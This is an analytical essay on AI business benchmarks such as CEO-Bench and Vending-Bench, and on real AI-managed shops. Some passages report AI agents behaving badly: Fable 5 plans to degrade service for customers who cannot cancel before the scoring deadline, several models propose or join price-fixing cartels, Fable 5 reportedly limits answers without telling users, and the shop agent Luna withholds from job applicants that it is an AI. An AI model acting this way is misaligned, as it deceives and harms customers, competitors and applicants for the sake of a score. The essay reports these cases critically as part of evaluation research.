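All 16 models started with the same tools, market and $1 million, so apart from luck, their results differed because of what they did. Chen and colleagues compared the logs of five models to see what they did differently. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had made money in their best runs, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 had gone bankrupt every time. The researchers did not include GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that made money.

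### Measuring four abilities

An agent at NovaMind has to work out facts about the market that no tool reports directly, such as which of the five advertising channels brings in the most customers from a particular group. The researchers measured how much of the advertising money for each group went to its best channel. Spreading the money at random would put 20 percent there. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than that, and the other three agents did worse.

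An agent that knew nothing could reach 20 percent by splitting its money equally, so the weaker agents, which did worse than that, must have favored worse channels and failed to correct the mistake. They may also have had too little time to correct it. Grok's runs in July lasted 36 days on average, which left it few records to learn from. Its poor choice of channels could be partly a result of its early bankruptcies as well as a cause of them.

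Forecasting is the ability to predict the delayed effects of decisions. Every simulated week, the agent had to predict its cash balance four weeks later, and the researchers calculated the percentage error. They averaged the errors from the first four weeks, when most of the companies still existed. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the other three agents.

A percentage error exaggerates the mistakes of an agent that is running out of money. Suppose two agents both overestimate their future cash by $100,000. The error is 12.5 percent for the one that actually has $800,000 left and 200 percent for the one that has $50,000. The measure also favors agents that spend almost nothing, since they can predict their balance almost perfectly. This advantage doesn't explain Fable 5's result, because the agent spent heavily in its first month.

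The researchers measured planning for several outcomes much more crudely, by counting how often each agent used the word "if" in its memos, the notes it wrote for itself. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the word more often than the other three.

The number of "ifs" a model writes is very weak evidence of planning. The count includes phrases like "Check if the new price is live", which isn't a plan, and misses plans like "cut advertising when cash drops below $300,000". It also counts a foolish contingency plan as much as a good one. Both of the stronger models in the comparison are Claude models from Anthropic, and the weaker ones come from three other companies, so the measure may only reflect a Claude writing habit. An easy way to check would be to count the "ifs" of Claude Haiku 4.5, which went bankrupt in two of its three July runs.

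Changing course means noticing and responding to market changes. In June, the researchers measured how quickly each model noticed a competitor's move, and The Decoder reported that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 beat the average of the other models. The revised paper omits this measure and keeps the other three. Its evidence on adaptation consists of the agents' memos and an experiment with weaker competitors.

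The three remaining measures all put the two successful models ahead. But with five models, a measure unrelated to success would put those two on top one time in ten by chance. Three such results are more convincing than one, but they aren't independent, because a generally more capable model will probably choose channels better, forecast better and write more careful notes. The comparison can't show which of these habits, if any, helped the two models make money.

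The fixed rule earned more than every agent in July without making forecasts or reacting to competitors, which counts against the idea that all four abilities are necessary. Its 24 rehearsals probably made up for much of its lack of foresight.

To separate cause from correlation, the researchers could tell Grok which channel is best for each group, change nothing else and see whether it survives longer. They could run the same test with a more accurate cash forecast. Grok's best July run cost $3.64 in model usage fees, so fifty runs at that price would cost less than one run with Fable 5.

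### Spending on particular customers

The agents also differed in how much of their development money went on targeted improvements, which are improvements for one customer group. Chen and colleagues give the share for five models:

| Model | Targeted share of development spending |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 25% |
| GLM 5.1 | 19% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% |

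The order matches the July ranking. The fixed rule fits the pattern too, with a targeted share of 97 percent.

This is better evidence than the "if" count because it has a mechanism, which is that targeted improvements give competitors less to copy. But the five models were selected from 16, and Sol is again not among them. If Sol earned its $11.31 million with a low targeted share, the pattern would be much less convincing.

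### How three agents made money

The three successful agents ran NovaMind in very different ways.

Claude Fable 5 ran a small business with high prices. By day 469 it had 7,061 customers, who were due to pay an average of about $167 a month, compared with $55 for the fixed rule's most expensive plan. It concentrated on one group of individual customers and still had them in the final week. Its cash balance fell and recovered repeatedly as it tried different prices, product budgets, server capacities and advertising plans, and its memos show that it kept revising its strategy until late in the run.

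Trying things out cost Fable 5 money at NovaMind in a way it had not on Vending-Bench 2, the newer version of the vending-machine test. There, Fable 5 turned $500 into an average of about $5,700 over five one-year runs. Its balance grew steadily after some early ups and downs, because an agent that has found good suppliers and products can keep restocking and selling. At NovaMind, the agent has to pay for development and advertising long before it learns whether they worked.

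Claude Opus 4.8 tried many approaches at first and built a larger early customer base than Fable 5. Once it had a cash reserve, it became passive and turned to what the researchers call "harvesting", collecting payments from existing customers instead of investing in growth. Its customer count fell to zero around the middle of the run.

GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster, mainly by signing up customers from a different group of individuals. It then let the customer base shrink gradually to zero by day 420, where it stayed for the last 80 days. The company still had the second-highest score in the July results.

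Claude Opus 4.7 took the opposite approach. It decided early on to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it used a narrower range of tools than Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Its best run in July ended with $70,620, but caution did not prevent bankruptcy in one of its three runs.

Willingness to experiment may therefore have helped the stronger agents, but it didn't keep them from failing. Their survival averages imply that Fable 5's unsuccessful July run lasted 385 days and Opus 4.8's only 134. If each model experimented just as much when it failed, experimenting would look more like a gamble than a skill, but the memos that the researchers describe can't show whether it did, because they come from each model's best run.

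### From renewal records to a cash forecast

On day 231, Opus 4.8 wrote a program to estimate how much money would come in the following week. The program had to predict how many customers would renew, which depends on budgets and quality requirements that Opus couldn't see, so it based the prediction on recent cancellations.

It sorted customers by when they had joined and which plan they were on. It labeled everyone who had joined by day 70 "loyal" and a set of later arrivals "marginal". Then it counted how many customers in each category had renewed or cancelled when their latest bill came due:

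| Customers | Due to renew | Stayed | Cancelled | Cancellation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, plan A | 3,301 | 948 | 2,353 | 71.3% |
| Loyal, plan B | 680 | 660 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Marginal, plan A | 10,613 | 0 | 10,613 | 100% |
| Marginal, plan B | 1,405 | 729 | 676 | 48.1% |

The program applied these rates to the customers due to renew the following week. For each category, it multiplied the number of customers by the share expected to stay and by the price. If a category had 50 or fewer past renewals, it assumed a cancellation rate of 50 percent for marginal customers and 15 percent for others. The total came to $142,127, and a more pessimistic estimate was $90,360.

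Sorting customers by category greatly changes how much revenue an agent would expect. If 1,000 loyal customers are due to pay $25 each for plan B, the company can expect about $24,300 from them at a cancellation rate of 2.9 percent. Across all four categories, 13,662 of 15,999 customers had cancelled, or 85 percent. An agent that applied this overall rate to the same loyal customers would expect less than $3,700.

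The table also shows that NovaMind had lost more than 13,000 customers in one week of renewals, with the worst losses on plan A. Even the plan A customers whom Opus 4.8 had labeled loyal were more likely to leave than newcomers on plan B. The price of plan A might have been too high, its usage quota too small, or a competitor's product too attractive. The program doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it forecasts how much money will come in and doesn't analyze why customers leave.

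Some of the "loyal" customers had been with the company since before day 70, so its customer count must have reached zero after this analysis. Opus 4.8 analyzed the data well enough to measure the collapse, but either could not stop it or did not try. A human chief executive with the same table would presumably have wanted to find out what was wrong with plan A.

### Preparing for day 500

Fable 5 wrote a similar program on day 469, when it had $12,587,222. The program forecast the company's cash week by week under several renewal rates, which is much more convincing evidence of planning than a count of the word "if".

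In Fable 5's middle scenario, 85 percent of the customers due in the following week would renew. They would pay about $290,000, and advertisements inside the product would bring in another $4,000. Computing power would cost $241,000, support and reliability $35,000, and server capacity about $9,000, leaving a profit of roughly $8,500. If only 40 percent renewed, Fable 5 would switch to a cheaper AI model and cut support to the minimum. It predicted a final balance of $12.60 million in the middle scenario and $12.65 million in the optimistic one, and the actual balance was $12.63 million.

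The same program contains a less admirable plan. Fable 5 planned to give all its customers a cheaper AI model in the third of the remaining weeks, when only 325 were due to renew, and to bring back the better one a week later, when 2,300 were. It expected only 8 percent of the 325 to stay. By its figures, the switch would lose about $39,000 in payments but save about $138,000 in computing costs, assuming that 85 percent would otherwise have renewed.

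The plan makes sense because simulated customers decide whether to stay only when their next bill is due. Thousands of others would get a worse product for a week with no chance to leave. The 325 had no more payments to make before day 500, so they would only cost the company money. Fable 5 also planned to cut its weekly spending on support and reliability from $35,000 to $7,000 by the end. Neglected support requests damage a company's reputation, but most of that damage would come after the final score.

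This behavior makes sense for any agent trying to maximize its cash balance on day 500. Suppose attracting a customer costs $30 and each monthly payment leaves $10 after costs. A customer who joins on day 100 and stays can make 13 payments by day 500, so the company gains $100. One who joins on day 450 makes a single payment, so the company loses $20. In this example, the agent should stop advertising around day 410. Product development stops being worthwhile near the end for the same reason.

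This doesn't fully explain why Sol had no customers left by day 420. It makes sense to stop looking for new customers at about that time, but existing ones could have made two or three more payments and would have been worth keeping unless they cost more to serve than they paid. That is possible because margins can be thin. Fable 5's customers, for example, paid about $167 a month and used about $150 worth of computing power. Sol may have sensibly closed an unprofitable business, or it may have failed to keep its customers, and we can't tell which from the final balance.

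Whether a boss who empties the company by the deadline has succeeded depends on what the owners wanted. An investor who put $1 million into a short-lived product and got back $11.3 million would probably be delighted, and companies do hire people to close down a declining business and return as much cash as possible. But most chief executives have to leave behind a company that can still operate the next day, and Sol's company could do so only by starting again. An empty company with $11.3 million scores higher on CEO-Bench than one with $11.2 million and 50,000 satisfied customers.

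The researchers could weaken this incentive by ending each run on a date the agent doesn't know, so that it always has to allow for another month of trading. They could also add an estimate of what the remaining customers are worth, as a buyer would. That would require the kind of judgment they avoided by using cash as the score, but even a crude estimate would distinguish Fable 5's company from Sol's.

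### Weaker competitors and a shorter run

Chen and colleagues also changed the test to see what made it hard. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 weaker competitors. Normally, when the agent improves its product, competitors can respond by raising customers' expectations 20 to 50 percent of the total improvement so far. If the agent has improved its product by 10 points, customers may suddenly expect 2 to 5 points more.

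The researchers tried lower shares of 10, 20 and 30 percent, competitors that follow a preset schedule whatever the agent does, and no competitors at all. Weaker competition generally led to better results, and removing it made the task much easier. They compared these results with Sonnet's best standard run, so an unlucky standard run is not a good explanation for the improvement.

The researchers conclude that a changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty. That is plausible, but removing the competitors, who raise expectations, gives the agent less to adapt to and also reduces the development spending it needs to keep its customers. A fairer test of adaptation would keep the total rise in expectations the same and vary only how predictable it is. If Sonnet did much better when it knew the dates and sizes of the increases in advance, the problem would be adaptation rather than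 expense.

In another experiment, the agents had to finish with as much cash as possible after only 50 days. None of the models the researchers tested ended with more cash than it started with. In June, according to The Decoder, only GPT-5.5 had managed this.

The researchers take this as a sign that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even toward a short-term goal. But 50 days may be too short to earn back an investment, so a strategy that works well over 500 days could easily look like a failure at that point. The fixed rule, for example, would spend about $338,000 on development, advertising and support in the first 50 days. At its middle price of $25, it would need about 13,500 monthly payments to recover that, and it doesn't start advertising until day 20.

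If nobody could make a profit that quickly, the best plan would be to do almost nothing. Spending money they had no time to earn back would still be a weakness in the agents, but a different one from poor coordination. GPT-5.5's success in June shows that a profit was possible under June's rules, but it's unclear whether it still was in July.

### Memory, harnesses and whose score it is

Replacing an agent's harness changed its behavior more than any other change the researchers made. Their own very simple harness gives the agent a folder on a Linux computer and tools to run commands and to read and edit files. They first tried two publicly available harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, but found that neither managed the agent's context reliably over 500 days.

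Context is the text a model can read when it decides what to do next, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. Over 500 days this text would become far too long, so a harness has to shorten it. The researchers' harness does this with a weekly clearing, about 70 times in a full run. Only the agent's memory file, where it keeps its notes, carries its reasoning from one week to the next.

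NovaMind's database keeps a history of prices and other settings, so an agent can still look up what it did, but not why. For example, an agent might raise the price of plan A on day 60, lose hundreds of customers and lower the price again. The database would contain both price changes and the cancellations, but the memory file would contain the lesson only if the agent had written it there. Without that note, the agent might raise the price again on day 120.

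An agent's notes can also lead it to make bad decisions. If one week's note recommends protecting cash, the agent reads that advice at the start of the next week without remembering the circumstances behind it. This might help explain why Opus 4.7 stayed so cautious, though nobody has tested it. A good test would be to replace the cautious advice in Opus 4.7's memory file from day 100 with Fable 5's notes and let Opus 4.7 continue.

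In July, the researchers also ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI made for their own models. Both agents took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. The researchers had seen the same pattern in June with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The researchers suspect the standing instructions are to blame, because both harnesses are meant for software development. A programming assistant should fix the problem and report back, whereas NovaMind's chief executive always has another week to manage. This is a reasonable guess, but the researchers couldn't fully inspect either product. The harnesses may also shorten the context differently, which could matter just as much. Putting the researchers' instructions into Claude Code and changing nothing else would help separate the two explanations.

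In the simulated online shop, GPT-5.6 Sol took far more actions than the best AI configuration but earned less, so taking fewer actions is not necessarily the cause of the weaker agents' poor results.

Memory settings vary in other tests too, sometimes between models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a test based on the game Earthborne Rangers. Its harness condenses most models' history once it reaches 250,000 tokens (fragments of words), but models in the Fable series can fill 90 percent of the context that Anthropic advertises for them. Epoch AI discloses this difference, so readers can judge whether a lead might come from the extra memory.

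A CEO-Bench score therefore measures the model and harness together. The model's name can also be misleading, as in June, when Opus 4.8 answered some requests that Fable 5 had refused. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also limits some of its answers without telling the user, so someone who reads the complete logs may still miss some cases.

Giving every model the same simple harness was a sensible way to compare them. But a company that wanted an AI boss would care about the best combination of model and harness, and the July scores may underestimate how well that would perform. The researchers compared their harness with two built for programmers. A harness designed for running a business, with a better memory and regular reminders to ask why customers are leaving, might have turned some of the July losses into profits.

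## Whether success in a simulation carries over to a real business

CEO-Bench's July results come from a simulated company and may not predict how a model would do in a real one. A reader who concludes from them that Claude Fable 5 is ready to run a real software business is assuming that they do, and so is one who concludes that AI bosses are a long way off because most models failed.

There is a good case for assuming that success in a simulation carries over to a real business. Real software companies, like the simulated one, pay for development long before customers pay them, lose customers who find the price too high, and can run out of cash while growing. If an agent can't cope with this in a simulator, where every tool works and every record is accurate, it will probably not cope when invoices are wrong and a supplier has stopped answering emails. Simulations also allow fair comparisons,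 because 16 models can each run the same company three times, which would be impossible with a real one.

A simulation is more useful for ruling models out than for recommending them. It contains only the difficulties programmed into it, so an agent can succeed there and still be ruined in a real business by a problem it never faced. Even failure is good evidence only if the simulation is easier than reality, and NovaMind is harder in some ways. A real founder can ask customers why they cancelled, borrow money, or hire someone who has done the job before, but NovaMind's agent can't.

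Success in the simulation may not carry over to a real business, partly because the results depend on the numbers chosen for the simulator. Chen and colleagues took the rule by which customers decide whether to subscribe from a 1978 economics paper, and they modelled booms and slumps on an index of business activity. Those are sensible choices, but an equation can have the right form and still use the wrong numbers. For example, a market where competitors copy 20 to 50 percent of every improvement is very different from one where they copy 5 percent.

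The scores also seem very sensitive to such details. If revising the rules caused most of the drop between June and July, moving a model to a real market could change its results at least as much, because a real market differs far more from either version of NovaMind than they differ from each other.

### Three other simulated companies

If running a business is a general skill, the models that do well at NovaMind should also do well in other simulations. If they did poorly there, their success at NovaMind would be less likely to carry over to a real company. Good results across simulations would still not prove much about real companies, since the simulations could all leave out the same things.

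*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, gives an agent one vending machine to run for a year. In *YC-Bench*, the agent runs a start-up that earns its income from contracts. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents up to four online shops to run at once.

| Simulation | Starting money | Best result | Date of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | $1 million | Claude Fable 5, $12.63 million (best of three runs) | 22 July 2026 |
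| Vending-Bench 2 | $500 | GPT-6 Astra, $15,515 (average of five runs) | 23 September 2026 |
| YC-Bench | $200,000 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.27 million (average of three runs) | 2 April 2026 |
| E-Commerce Bench | 100,000 yuan | GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.43 million yuan (average of five runs) | August 2026 |

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 searches the internet for suppliers, emails them, stocks the machine and sets the prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or advertise one thing and deliver another, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. Andon Labs added these problems after its experience with real vending machines.

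Language models play the suppliers, which Chen and colleagues consider a weakness because a simulated supplier may reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe. Their own simulator avoids this by using fixed formulas for customers. As a result, an agent cannot use a good argument to win a sale or a better deal at NovaMind, although a real boss spends much of the day persuading people.

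GPT-6 Astra beat the next model, Claude Opus 5, by more than $4,000, but still made only a quarter of what might be possible. Epoch AI's summary of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Because the estimate is for a strategy, it doesn't show what an actual person would earn.

In YC-Bench the agent chooses contracts, assigns eight employees to them and pays wages every month. About a third of the clients at least triple the amount of work once the agent has accepted their contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so unless it writes down which clients cheated, it will probably work for them again.

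Five of the 12 models made a profit on average. The three best accepted far fewer bad contracts than the rest, because they noticed which clients offered them and wrote themselves rules to avoid those clients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote good rules but was bad at following them. In one run it worked out a correct formula for whether its team could meet a deadline and decided to take one task at a time, but on the next turn it accepted four without checking any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had only a month's money left, and later accepted a contract from a client whose contracts had always failed.

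Part of Sonnet's trouble may come from its instructions to run several tasks at once when possible. It averaged about seven at a time, more than eight employees could handle. A real owner who gave the same careless instruction might get the same result, but it would be unfair to blame the model's judgment for all of this.

E-Commerce Bench has the closest connection to real commercial data, since its 6,886 products and 576 suppliers come from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. The researchers include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models appear in the ranking. But the ranking shows no suspicious pattern, with other companies' models in five of the top six places and Qwen's newest release in the other.

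About a quarter of the suppliers in the simulation cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol sent these dishonest suppliers 18.5 percent of its spending on orders and still earned more than any other model, while Claude Opus 4.7 sent them 0.12 percent and came eighth of 18. The simulator limits losses from fraud. Suppliers who overcharge stay within the range of honest prices, and those who deliver short or faulty goods still deliver most of the order. A real supplier can take the whole payment and disappear, which would make Sol's trusting approach look much worse.

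The agents also learned little over the year. Sixteen of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting a better price when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. Of 1,141 agreements with cheating suppliers, 943 were for an item the agent bought from that supplier at least twice.

### Too many advisers?

Dai and colleagues had models move money between business units based on conflicting advice from four executives. They most often faulted the models for moving too little money. They conclude that models that engage more deeply with conflicting views tend to act less decisively.

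Their averages don't show this. Across the five models, the scores for reconciling advice and for boldness rise together (the correlation is about 0.86). The boldness score isn't conclusive either, because it rewards moving by a suitable amount, which is sometimes small.

Results differed between two worked examples. In one, a company short of cash had a promising unit that needed investment. Gemma and GPT-OSS, the two models best at reconciling advice, moved 14 and 12 percent of the money, more than two of the other models and less than the third. In the other, a shock had cut a unit's market by 35 percent. Gemma and GPT-OSS moved 11 and 15 percent, while Qwen-Plus and Nemotron moved 22 and 19 percent and scored higher. Weighing every view may slow a model when it needs to reverse course quickly, but five models with one attempt per scenario are too few to establish that.

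The advisers weren't independent, because one model wrote all four opinions and then chose between them. In a real business, a finance chief who loses an argument may come back the next morning with new figures.

### Where the rankings agree

None of those five models appears in CEO-Bench, but several models appear in the other tests:

| Model | CEO-Bench, rank of 16 | E-Commerce Bench, rank of 18 | Vending-Bench 2 |
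|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 2 | about $5,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 1 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4 | outside the top ten |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 4 | 13 | outside the top ten |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 8 | $10,937 |
| GLM 5.2 | 9 | 6 or 15, depending on reasoning effort | $8,314 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 3 | $7,524 |

CEO-Bench and E-Commerce Bench rank the top models fairly similarly, but their agreement is weak further down. Across the 11 models in both tests (counting a preview version of DeepSeek V4 Pro), the rank correlation is about 0.44, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Two unrelated rankings of 11 models would agree at least that well nearly one time in ten.

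Vending-Bench 2 reverses part of the ranking. Fable 5's best run at NovaMind ended with 179 times as much cash as Opus 4.7's, but Fable 5 earned about half as much as Opus 4.7 when running a vending machine. Opus 4.7's habit of protecting its cash may explain the reversal, since it would do little harm with a vending machine but a lot at NovaMind, where investments take much longer to pay off.

Opus 4.7 was also the best bargainer in E-Commerce Bench, and Andon Labs reports that the leading models in Vending-Bench 2 are good at getting low prices. A skill such as bargaining may therefore carry over from one business to another better than total profit does. An owner choosing a model for a real company would learn more by asking which skills the company needs than by looking up the overall winner.

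Two simulations of nearly the same online shop can also rank models differently. In MerchantBench, Qwen 3.7 Max's best result beat GPT-5.6 Sol's. In E-Commerce Bench, Sol earned almost nine times as much as Qwen. The two benchmarks use different harnesses and rules, but a real shop would also differ from both in these ways.

YC-Bench and CEO-Bench have only three models in common. Grok 4.20 came last in both. Gemini 3 Flash nearly doubled its money in YC-Bench by repeating the same four commands every turn, but it bankrupted NovaMind in all three CEO-Bench runs.

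More reasoning did not always help. GLM 5.2 earned 301,000 yuan in E-Commerce Bench at a high reasoning setting but only 115,000 at the maximum. According to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 post by Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 also ran a vending machine much better at the high setting than at the maximum, though Fable 5 did about equally well at every setting. CEO-Bench ran every model at its maximum, so some models might have scored higher in July with less reasoning.

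A high score can also come from conduct that would get a real company into court. In a version of the vending test with competing machines, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices. It wrote, "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant." Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 deceived others less and joined fewer price cartels than earlier models, but it earned less and so scored lower, because the score counts only money.

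Newer models still behave this way. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices once they learned that they were competing. Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

### The Cambridge car company

An earlier experiment included human players, which CEO-Bench lacks. Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at Cambridge, who described it in *Harvard Business Review* in September 2024, had 344 people run a simulated car company and gave the same job to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The participants were students at universities in Central and South Asia and senior executives at a South Asian bank.

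Each round represented a year, in which the player made decisions about car design, prices and other matters. The player aimed to make the company as valuable as possible and to keep the job. A simulated board could dismiss a chief executive who missed its targets.

GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the board dismissed it sooner than it dismissed the best students. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit without preparing for the simulation's sudden shocks, which included a collapse in demand like the one during the pandemic. The best students had kept their inventory low and avoided rigid commitments. The bank executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, so the weakness does not seem unique to AI.

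Mudassir and colleagues concluded that AI would not replace chief executives outright but would take over much of their analysis, and that people and AI would get the best results by working together. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it compared people against a model but did not test the two working together.

GPT-4o is now more than two years old. Dai and colleagues summarise research from 2026 in which newer models wrote coherent strategies but struggled to adapt and to respond to competitors. In their own example of a market shock, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of GPT-4o's generation, reallocated only 3 percent of the money and received the lowest score, while Qwen-Plus reacted strongly and received the highest. Neither the research they summarise nor their example repeats the car experiment with a current model.

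A reckless approach was profitable in E-Commerce Bench, even though the benchmark includes natural disasters and supply-chain shocks. Among the 14 models that never went bankrupt, the two biggest earners, Sol and Fable 5, kept the smallest cash reserves on average. Three models that always kept more than 15,000 yuan in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh.

GPT-4o lost its job at the car company because it kept a small reserve, while a small reserve helped Sol win with its shops. The difference may be mostly due to how severe the programmed shocks were. An owner would need to know how often serious shocks hit their trade to tell which result applies to their firm, and the scores from these simulations can't provide that information.

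### Real vending machines

In a trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small vending shop with real goods and customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that in the first phase, Claudius lost money, had an identity crisis and let employees persuade it to sell tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

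In the second phase, the agent had newer models and better tools, including software for keeping track of customers. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on. The Decoder reports that people could still manipulate the agent and that legal problems remained.

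This is the best evidence that progress in simulations accompanies progress in real businesses, since newer models also earn more in Vending-Bench 2. But Anthropic changed both the tools and the model during the same period and kept adjusting the setup, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from a better model. CEO-Bench also shows that a harness can greatly affect results.

Futurism compares a real trial with a simulated one. In the real trial, an agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, later turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in the simulation, Vending-Bench 2. Because the trials used different models, the comparison can't show whether Opus 4.6 would have made similar purchases in a real business.

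The real businesses were also small and sheltered. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with total sales of just over $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. People who work at an AI company may be more forgiving customers than most, but they are also more likely to try to trick the machine.

Those machines would allow a much better test of the assumption. Andon Labs could assign several models at random to comparable machines, keep the tools unchanged for six months, and publish each model's profit beside its score in Vending-Bench 2. If the models ranked in the same order on both, the simulation would deserve much more trust, at least for vending machines. Andon Labs' founders seem likely to be sympathetic, since according to the notes to their podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*, benchmark scores don't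 always represent how a model performs in the real world. The company has also already put AI in charge of a shop and a café.

### Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company

A software company would be a closer match for NovaMind, and the start-up Skyfall AI wants to buy one to demonstrate its technology. Hemmadi (2026), in *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*, reported on 20 July that Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on an existing firm. Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, speaks of "a completely automated enterprise". In BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), he puts the opportunity "in the trillions" because Skyfall hopes to automate every part of every business.

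Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* reports that the startup's founders first tested their AI on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a computer game about running a theme park. Going from that game to a real company is an unusually large step. Gizmodo writes that the AI would run "much of" the company, which leaves room for people to do the rest.

UNLEASH's *The AI CEO experiment is testing the wrong thing* (2026) says the target is to double the firm's revenue within six months, which requires growth of about 12 percent a month. The article objects to the idea of an AI chief executive but praises Skyfall for promising to publish its failures as well as its successes, because many claims about AI in business are impossible to disprove.

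The promise is welcome, but doubling revenue is a poor target because the AI could meet it while losing money. If the firm takes in $20,000 a month, the AI could double that by spending $50,000 a month on advertising and lose money on every new customer. NovaMind's agents at least had to finish with cash. A target for profit, or for revenue with a limit on spending, would be harder to meet without improving the business.

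A single company also gives nothing to compare the result with. If revenue doubles, the cause might be the AI, the new owner's money, the people who still work there or a good year for that kind of software. Skyfall could buy two similar firms, put the AI in charge of one chosen by coin toss and leave the other under its human managers. Two firms would still be a very small sample, but opposite results under the AI and the human managers would be much more informative than either result alone.

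According to coverage from July, Skyfall was still planning the experiment and had not yet bought a company. Even if it had completed a purchase on 20 July, the six-month experiment would not end until late January 2027, so it can't have finished yet.

### Failures inside and outside the simulator

Several of the real-world failures had already appeared in simulations. Claudius's identity crisis, for example, resembles what happened in the original Vending-Bench. YC-Bench reports that agents there fell into "meltdown" loops, believed things that weren't true and made legal threats.

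Agents in both simulations and real businesses also spend money on stock that brings none back. The agent that bought a PlayStation did this in a real business. In a simulation, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four online shops with goods in January, failed to sell enough of them and went bankrupt in May. Agents also accept bad deals in both settings. In simulations they return to suppliers who have cheated them, and in Anthropic's office they gave in to staff who wanted cheap tungsten.

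Unlike most of these simulations, the tungsten sale also involved an office full of people who could keep thinking of new tricks. Customers at NovaMind and in E-Commerce Bench decide by formula whether to buy. They can leave, but they can't make up a reason they deserve a discount, tell their friends it worked and come back with a better story. E-Commerce Bench does have cheating suppliers, but they follow a fixed set of scams.

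Legal trouble also appeared only outside the simulations. CEO-Bench leaves out compliance with the law, and agents in the vending simulation fix prices without lowering their score. Physical work is missing as well. Someone has to fill real vending machines, which Andon Labs does for a fee when an agent asks, so even an agent that makes every business decision depends on people to carry some of them out.

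Simulators could include more of what a real business faces. A fine for price-fixing would take a few lines of code, but customers as inventive as Anthropic's employees would be much harder to program.

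## Managing people: what happens when employees answer to an AI

A line manager hires people, schedules their shifts and time off, judges their work and corrects their mistakes. The manager also has to keep staff willing to come in and occasionally dismiss someone. CEO-Bench tests none of this, so a high score doesn't show how an agent would deal with an employee who is often late.

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has tried using AI agents to manage real staff. From April 2026, an agent called Luna managed Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona managed Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents were generous to their employees, and both businesses lost money, but the losses had less to do with the generosity than most of the coverage suggests.

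### How the shop and the café work

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes a San Francisco shop managed by an AI called Luna. Andon Labs took out a three-year lease and instructed Luna to run a profitable shop there, with a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and access to the internet. Luna chose the stock (books, candles, prints and games), set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

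Schäfer reports that Luna can also use the shop's bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. Employees mostly write to it on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and customers reach it by picking up a blue telephone. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post archived on gwern.net, Luna listed decisions it had made that week without human approval, including stock orders and changes to employees' shifts. It referred problems it couldn't solve, such as a broken checkout tool, to "the Board", presumably its overseers at Andon Labs.

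Mona runs on Google's Gemini, and Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Luna's model as Claude Opus 4.8, which came third in CEO-Bench's July results. The Next Web names it as Sonnet 4.6, an older and weaker model. Andon Labs may have switched from one to the other.

Andon Labs legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). This protection is sensible, but it makes the trial less risky for staff than a real job under an AI. Employees whose pay depended on Luna's judgement might have been much less relaxed about its mistakes.

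### Hiring

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. Some got an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. The Next Web reports that Luna rejected computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna also didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said this was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it might put off good candidates. That is a reason to tell them, because anyone who would turn down a job with an AI boss has a strong interest in knowing before they accept it.

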